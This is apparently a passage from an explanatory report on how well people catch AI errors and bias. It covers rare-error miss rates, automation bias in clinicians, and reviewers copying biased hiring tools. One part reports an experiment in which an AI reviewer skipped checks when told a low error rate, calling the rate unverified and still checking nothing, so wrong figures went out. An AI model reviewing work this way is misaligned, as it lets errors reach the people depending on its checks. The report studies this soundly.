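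The two readings differed in more than prevalence, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases weren't current patients, which should have made them less careful there, so Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result. They add that the ideal experiment can't be run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images.

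The radiologists did much better than the formula for β would suggest. Going from one cancer in two images to one in 100 makes β 99 times as large. If a reader with the skill that the six showed in the laboratory adjusted fully to this, and each kind of error mattered as much as before, they would miss about 92% of the cancers. The actual miss rate was 30%. One likely reason is that misses mattered more, because a missed cancer can kill a patient in the clinic but not in a laboratory. People may also adjust less than would be optimal under the theory. Either way, the 44% in the worked example is what a rational reviewer should catch if a miss is given one particular weight, and conscientious people may well catch more.

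Wolfe's review describes the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical cancer tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers, too, are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. It calls the effect stubborn, although researchers have tried to reduce it with planted cases and other methods.

A prevalence of 1% is still ten times the hospital's rate of one in 1,000. The nearest evidence for anything that rare comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of these searches and describes detection of the rarest items as "disturbingly poor". Players have less reason to be careful than clinicians do, but no hospital could collect millions of searches with known answers.

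### The part that feedback plays

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the images contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, meaning that they required more evidence before reporting a target. The average effect was 1.8 on a standardised scale on which psychologists usually call 0.8 large. There was no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a distraction. The paper also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

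The shift in criterion was also larger, by about 1.0 on the same scale, when participants were told after each image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. They warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect, since few jobs provide feedback after every decision.

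A clinician who approves a harmful reply may never learn of it, because the patient might recover, see another doctor or never connect the injury with the message. But clinicians do find out when a suspicion was unfounded, because they check the record and see that the draft was right. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, most suspicions will end that way, which may well make the clinician slower to check the next time.

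The size of the average effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies in the collection found larger shifts, a pattern that often appears when studies with weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%, so applying the result to the hospital requires extrapolating well beyond the data.

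### Wandering minds

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rare harm. A wandering mind is not, and it may cause many of the misses.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. Participants still missed a larger share of the Ts when they were rare, even though they never learned whether their answers were right, so this low-prevalence effect doesn't require feedback.

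People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms. On displays that contained a T, the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering than the other group. Once the researchers took mind wandering into account, how common targets were usually added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

Dewis and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in their title. They write that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it, partly because their statistical models often fitted the data about equally well. They also relied on participants' own reports, and asking people about daydreaming every few displays probably brings some of them back to the task. People who work without such interruptions may therefore drift more than the participants did.

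These results are in some tension with the meta-analysis. Distraction should make a reviewer worse at telling targets from non-targets, which would show up as lower sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in sensitivity. If the misses come from a strict criterion, meaning that reviewers need strong evidence before they flag a case, a hospital can reduce them by persuading clinicians that a miss is worse than they thought, though false alarms will increase. This persuasion won't help clinicians who miss targets because they are distracted.

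### From images to text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from searching images, which differs from reading a draft. A tumour or a knife has a location in the image, and a person who looks there has a fair chance of recognising it. A harmful reply may contain nothing that looks wrong. In the ibuprofen example, the clinician can spot the danger only by comparing the advice with the record or with something they remember. The image experiments did not measure how often reviewers make that comparison.

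Fewer studies have tested written material than images, and their results are mixed. In one experiment, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, which matches the results with images.

Levari and colleagues found the opposite when people judged research proposals. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and read proposals that ranged from highly ethical to highly unethical, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018). As the experimenters made unethical proposals rarer, participants began to reject innocuous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, because people widen their idea of a problem when they see less of it. In related experiments with coloured dots, this happened even when people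 were paid to resist it.

If clinicians behaved like these participants, they would raise more false alarms when harm was rare, and might even catch a larger share of it. Feedback seems to account for much of the contradiction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people doing the same kind of task became less willing to report the rare category when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. But in several tasks closer to real work, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias towards missing things without causing a clear bias the other way.

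The effect of rarity probably also depends on the kind of harm. Whether a proposal is unethical or a reply too brusque is a matter of degree, so a reviewer's standard can shift, but a dose ten times too high is wrong however rarely it occurs. A clinician who seldom sees a bad draft might therefore become fussier about tone while still overlooking wrong doses. A hospital that counted only edits would then mistake the fussiness for vigilance. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with AI drafts.

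### When a check costs more than it saves

Even a reviewer who wants to be careful must decide whether opening the record is worth the time. Lijo (2026) treats this decision as a calculation in *Counting the Bandages*.

Lijo's example is a business brief with nine figures. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. Correcting a wrong figure after the brief is sent takes 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5% (27 divided by 600). Below that rate, a reviewer who wants to minimise total time should send the brief without checking it.

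The same calculation for the hospital shows how the incentive to check goes wrong. Suppose comparing a draft with the patient's record takes two minutes. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the check is worthwhile if a harmful reply takes more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, from the people it affects. An injured patient can easily lose more than that. But the clinician spends the two minutes every time, and someone else usually bears the consequences of the error. Two minutes is also four times what the drafting tool is supposed to save on each message.

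Reviewers can also check partially, and Lijo extends the calculation to cover this. Assume that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. The best amount of checking then depends on a threshold:

q† = κ / (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing an error found in time)

If the model's error rate is below q†, checking isn't worth any time. Above it, the best reviewer checks just long enough that errors escape at the rate q†, whatever the model's own error rate. With κ = 5 minutes, an escape cost of 600 and a repair cost of 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. So improving the model from 10% errors to 1% wouldn't improve the finished work, because the reviewer would spend less time checking and just as many errors would escape. The top two rows of the hospital table show nearly the same result, reached in a different way.

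This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If they underestimate it tenfold, they check too little, and in Lijo's model the loss can reach 6.7κ per draft, or about 33 minutes in the example. If they overestimate it tenfold, they lose only 1.4κ, or 7 minutes, to unnecessary checking. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards a higher estimate.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, and states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked briefs drafted by a smaller model. Its instructions included the example's figures for the time taken by checking and by missed errors. With a known error rate of 2% of drafts, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked every figure about half of the time, and at 10% or more it always did. In another test, 30% of the drafts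 contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

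A busy clinician is unlikely to follow explicit arithmetic as the reviewer in that experiment did, but still needs some idea of how often the model is wrong. Usually nobody gives clinicians a figure, so they judge from experience, which includes the harmful drafts they caught but not the ones they missed. Suppose the hospital's clinicians catch 44 of the 100 harmful drafts in a year, as in the worked example, and never hear about the other 56. To them, the prevalence appears to be 44 in 100,000. For a reviewer with the same skill who weighs errors the same way, the best policy at that prevalence catches only 29% of harmful drafts, so the model will look even safer next year.

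## Do trained professionals notice when the AI they rely on is wrong?

Most participants in those experiments searched an image without any hint of the answer. The hospital's clinicians start from a finished reply in fluent medical English and must decide whether to disagree with it. Good suggestions can make a reviewer more accurate, but bad ones can make them less accurate than if they had worked alone.

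### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to side with the machine. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning. Mosier and Skitka wrote in 1996 that people use automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A clinician with this bias checks the record less carefully because the AI has already written a draft.

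Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A clinician who reads an AI's draft before the patient's record may look for facts that fit the draft and give less weight to the rest. Even a clinician who is sceptical of AI in general can anchor on a particular draft.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent in both cases, so the hospital would probably not avoid the problem by having junior colleagues write the drafts.

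*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of error that result from over-reliance on AI. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks for a repeat prescription and mentions that their stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the AI drafts a reply describing this as harmless and the clinician approves it, that is a commission error. If the draft covers only the prescription and the clinician never raises the possible bleeding, that is an omission error. The omission may be harder to spot because every sentence in the draft could be true.

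### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

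| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the images wrong. A hospital that measured only everyday accuracy could easily conclude that junior reviewers were as safe as senior ones.

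The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did compared with having no AI. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and that the ratings didn't affect any patients.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes tested omission errors by comparing readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, they caught a median of 71% when working unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases that would include many AI errors. But the result is more worrying for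 the hospital than if the readers had believed a false statement, because there was none to believe. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that they caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

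### An AI that gets steadily worse

An AI system can also work well for months and then start to fail, for instance after a software fault or a change in the patient population. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was an AI system. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, 40% were junior doctors working under supervision, and 23% were experienced physicians.

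The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers to suit the experiment. The 40 recordings were split into four blocks of ten, and half of each block was abnormal. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

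Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers show how well physicians did without the AI.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy didn't change significantly, so the recordings had not simply become harder. In the last three blocks, physicians with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than unaided physicians, so their oversight met only one of Schlicker and colleagues' two standards for success.

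Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy is also the share of errors they caught. Guessing at random would have caught 50%, because there were only two possible answers. Participants who committed to their own answer first caught just 52%, although the researchers had expected this group to do better.

In the first block, the physicians scored 81% with the AI's help, while the AI would have scored 90% by itself. The physicians must therefore have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the one wrong answer in the block.

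Clinicians at the hospital could cancel out the benefit of review by making harmless drafts harmful. If they catch a third of the 100 harmful drafts in a year, they stop about 33. Introducing harm into 33 of the 99,900 harmless drafts, or about one in 3,000, would undo that gain. Rejecting a correct "normal" for a heart sound always produces an error, whereas most edits to a good letter leave it harmless. Still, the hospital will overestimate the benefit of review if it counts only the errors clinicians remove and not the ones they add.

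Few participants noticed that the AI was getting worse. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, the midpoint of a five-point scale, even though the AI got everything wrong in the last block. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

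The researchers list several limitations. Participants could not see a patient or check vital signs. The blocks always came in the same order, and the collapse was much quicker than many real failures would be. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so it is impossible to tell which did more damage. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, but accounting for experience did not change the findings.

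Some real failures have gone unnoticed on a much larger scale. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to judge how the system performs overall.

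### When doctors can see the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn to distrust a bad AI system when they see what happens to their patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians recruited online each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

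The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, with an average of 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

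The physicians also made the labels look accurate by following them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the AI was right.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Among both the "highly sensitive" patients and the others, 70% recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, which tends to arise when people use a treatment often and most patients get better anyway. They had earlier found the same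 pattern among ordinary internet users, so medical training gave no obvious protection.

Physicians who were sceptical of AI didn't seem to do better either. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. On this evidence, the hospital could not find better reviewers by choosing staff who say they distrust AI.

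The main weakness of these experiments is that the physicians could not check the labels against their medical knowledge, because the researchers had invented both the disease and the drug. Vinas and colleagues concede that following an apparently validated system may be reasonable in that position, but argue that the physicians' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen. This argument is persuasive for the useless drug, which physicians could have identified by comparing treated with untreated patients. The experiments are weaker evidence about familiar medicine, where a doctor may recognise bad advice at once. But they give reason to doubt that experience alone will correct misplaced trust, particularly in the hospital, where clinicians often never learn what happened after they sent a reply.

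### Advice from a language model

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that give a label or a rating. Language models also give reasons. These could help a physician spot a mistake, or they could make the mistake more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

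*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, from NEJM Clinician, describes a study that offered one group of participants unmodified AI advice and another group flawed advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. Three blinded physicians scored the participants' reasoning, and the average was 85% in the group offered unmodified advice and 73% in the group offered flawed advice. Participants' top diagnoses were correct in 91% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second.

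These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, and those were no harder than the rest, the physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of them. They still resisted or ignored most of the bad advice, and did much better than the radiologists. But they had more than 12 minutes for each case, while a clinician reviewing drafts may have less than one, and Van Zyl notes that automation bias is more common under time pressure.

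These physicians could still be misled by the AI's errors after taking the course. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

Physicians can also trust a model too little. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many physicians with the model must have had better answers available than the ones they gave, but the trial did not establish whether they asked poor questions or rejected good advice.

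AI seems to help more with images than with diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its work on images is easier to check. When a program marks a spot on a scan, the doctor can check it with a quick look, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the hospital's drafts well. A clinician can compare a dose in a draft with the medication list in seconds, but judging whether the advice suits the patient may require working out the reply from scratch.

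More encouraging evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, in which O'Sullivan and colleagues tested a medical language model called AMIE. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, nine general cardiologists assessed data from 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with and without the model's help. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and that assessments made with the model had fewer errors overall.

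This is a success for human review, and the errors were the model's own rather than ones planted by researchers. Two things limit how well the result applies to hospitals. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a feature the model described that was not in the scan report. And because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any errors they failed to recognise.

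### When a pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

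When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
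| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no sound basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it also fits the heart-sound experiment, where physicians working with the AI did worse than the AI alone when it was 90% accurate and better than it when it was failing.

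The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found also makes human review look less promising as models improve. A model that makes a harmful error once in 1,000 drafts may well be more reliable than a tired clinician, and if the pattern holds, adding the clinician should reduce average performance. But an average can hide the cases that matter most. A clinician who remembers yesterday's phone call about a patient's failing kidneys is better than the model on that patient, even if the model is better on most others. The pair can outperform either one alone if the clinician intervenes only in such cases.

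The type of task also matters. Pairing people with AI lowered performance when they had to choose between fixed options. It seemed to raise performance when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, though that gain was not statistically significant. The hospital's work involves both, since writing a reply is creative but approving or rejecting a finished draft is a choice. Neither participants' expertise nor showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made a significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single workplace.

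Breast screening provides better evidence on rare harm, because fewer than one in 100 women who attend have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the reading work by 44%. If it had also missed more dangerous cancers, more tumours should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which rules out a large increase.

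So people with AI can do at least as well as people alone in real work where the targets are rare. But the trial didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, so the improvement may come more from the AI catching what people miss than from people catching the AI's errors.

People's unaided performance can also change after AI is introduced. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22% of the patients they examined without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, a hospital that first measures its clinicians' unaided performance after introducing AI will set too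 low a standard.

### Errors in experiments and errors at work

Advice was wrong far more often in most of these experiments than in the hospital, where the assumed rate is 0.1%. It was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, half of the cases in the flawed-advice trial, and 10% to 100% of the heart sounds in each block.

The high error rates in these experiments exaggerate the total harm automation bias would do. A clinician who approved every AI reply unread would send about 300 harmful replies per 1,000 at a 30% error rate, but only one at 0.1%. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how often clinicians catch errors than of how many patients an AI system would injure.

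These studies probably overstate how often professionals would catch AI errors at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Professionals would also have much longer at work to build up trust in the AI. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear, while the hospital's clinicians would typically see hundreds of harmless drafts between two harmful ones.

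Clinicians may catch more errors at work than in studies, because they may know the patient, can open the full record, and have a stronger reason to care about the result. Researchers may also plant subtler errors than a real model makes. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, despite the higher stakes. And knowing the patient only helps if clinicians stop to use that knowledge, which automation bias makes less likely.

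To measure its own catch rate on natural errors, the hospital would need someone else to recheck the drafts that clinicians had approved.

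## Can a reviewer catch bias by checking outputs one at a time?

Rechecking approved drafts would reveal wrong doses and missing warnings, because each of those errors appears in a single draft. Bias is often harder to find because it can be a difference in how often two groups of people get a certain result, which a reviewer can't see by reading one draft at a time.

### A gap that no single file shows

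Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to shortlist job applicants, and a reviewer must approve each decision. The applicants belong to two equally qualified groups, A and B. The tool shortlists 30% of group A and 24% of group B.

The reviewer opens the file of a rejected applicant from group B, who is competent but no better than many group A applicants the tool also rejected. The decision looks reasonable, and the reviewer could go through every file this way and find nothing to object to.

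Anyone who counts will see the problem. In 1,000 files from each group, the tool shortlists 300 people from group A and 240 from group B. A standard test shows whether chance could explain the difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of files, and p is the rate for both groups together (27%). The result is z ≈ 3.0. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 400 such comparisons.

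A short tally wouldn't be enough. With 100 files per group, the same rates give z ≈ 0.96, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The employer needs about 850 files per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The formula for residual harm doesn't fit this kind of harm, because it assumes that each output is either harmful or harmless. At group A's rate, 60 more people from group B would have made the shortlist. They are among the 760 the tool rejected, but often nobody can say which 60 they are, so it makes little sense to ask what share of them the reviewer caught.

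Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to counter discrimination, though they concede that this may be "a high expectation". They distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where different groups get similar results in proportion to their size. A reviewer who sees only one file can't check for either kind, because both require comparing cases.

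### When reviewers can compare applicants

Letting reviewers see applicants side by side may not solve the problem. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Many employers say they also combine AI with human review. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

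In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two came from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. The fifth applicant lacked the qualifications, which helped hide the study's purpose and exposed participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided that applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

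Participants did the first task without AI. In the other three, the AI's recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. They also reversed the direction for some participants, so that the AI favoured the applicants whom the real models had ranked lower. These were the results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

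| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other applicants | 0% | 9% |

On their own, participants showed no significant preference, but when the AI was moderately biased, their choices reproduced its bias almost exactly. The four serious applicants were equally good, so following the AI never led to a visible mistake in any one task. Each participant also saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, far too little to reveal a pattern.

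Severe bias was easier to notice, and participants copied it slightly less. They still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones.

Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them. When the severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as white men in high-status jobs, their choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average from those they made without AI. When the bias contradicted the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 points. These participants may have resisted only the kind of bias they had learned to expect. An employer that warned its reviewers about bias in one direction could therefore leave them vulnerable to bias in the other.

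Taking an implicit association test before choosing applicants also seemed to help. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to pick people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The evidence is weak, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the specific comparisons was significant. Test scores also didn't predict participants' choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded that stereotypes exist.

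The participants came from an online panel, and many had little experience of hiring. They also had nothing at stake, since the applicants were fictitious. Professionals might do better, particularly if they knew that the AI was biased.

### When reviewers know about the bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether reviewers can catch bias by checking AI outputs one at a time (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

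The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public in the same two countries. They each spent five minutes adding up numbers, which stood in for doing a job. They also each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" kind used applicants' gender and nationality, and the "fair" kind did not.

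The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much a chosen borrower had repaid. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair system and a third with the generic one.

Participants didn't have to discover the bias themselves, because the researchers told them that the generic system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a participant could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

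Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants often overruled both systems. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But these overrides did not remove the generic system's bias.

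Participants' own preferences explain part of this. Before the task, they had said what kind of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices equally with the fair system, the generic one and no AI. The researchers had worried that people might use a fair AI as a baseline for discriminating more precisely. They found no sign of this, but the fair AI didn't weaken people's preferences either. An employer therefore can't treat a high rate of overrides as proof that its reviewers are correcting bias, since some overrides may introduce it.

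Participants also had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. The generic system predicted applicants' results more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85% in the hiring task), and most participants would have earned more by following whichever system they had. The researchers trained and tested the systems on the same small group of applicants, so those accuracies may be too high, but the conflict between fairness and results is realistic. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer rules on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

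### Child welfare workers who narrowed a gap

The best evidence on the other side comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect. State law requires them to investigate certain allegations of abuse. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide whether to investigate the rest.

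The tool searches county records about everyone named in a report and produces a risk score from 1 to 20. Its first version made two predictions for each child: the chance of a new report within two years if staff didn't investigate, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if they did. It displayed only the highest score for any child in the report. A caseworker assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then saw the recommendation and the score and decided whether to investigate. The highest scores triggered an investigation by default, but supervisors overrode this for 21% of the children with those scores.

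Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every score of 15 or more. The county later supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. These are the corrected shares of children whose cases led, or would have led, to an investigation:

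| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

So the staff cut the gap by more than half. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors to find out why.

Staff believed the tool gave too much weight to a family's history with public services. The county has many records on a family that uses welfare and public clinics, but almost none on a family with private insurance and a private therapist. Black families in the county were more likely to have such records, so staff narrowed the racial gap by correcting for them case by case. GroupLens (2022), a university research lab, describes one worker who disregarded a parent's ten-year-old prison record because it had no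 bearing on the child's current situation.

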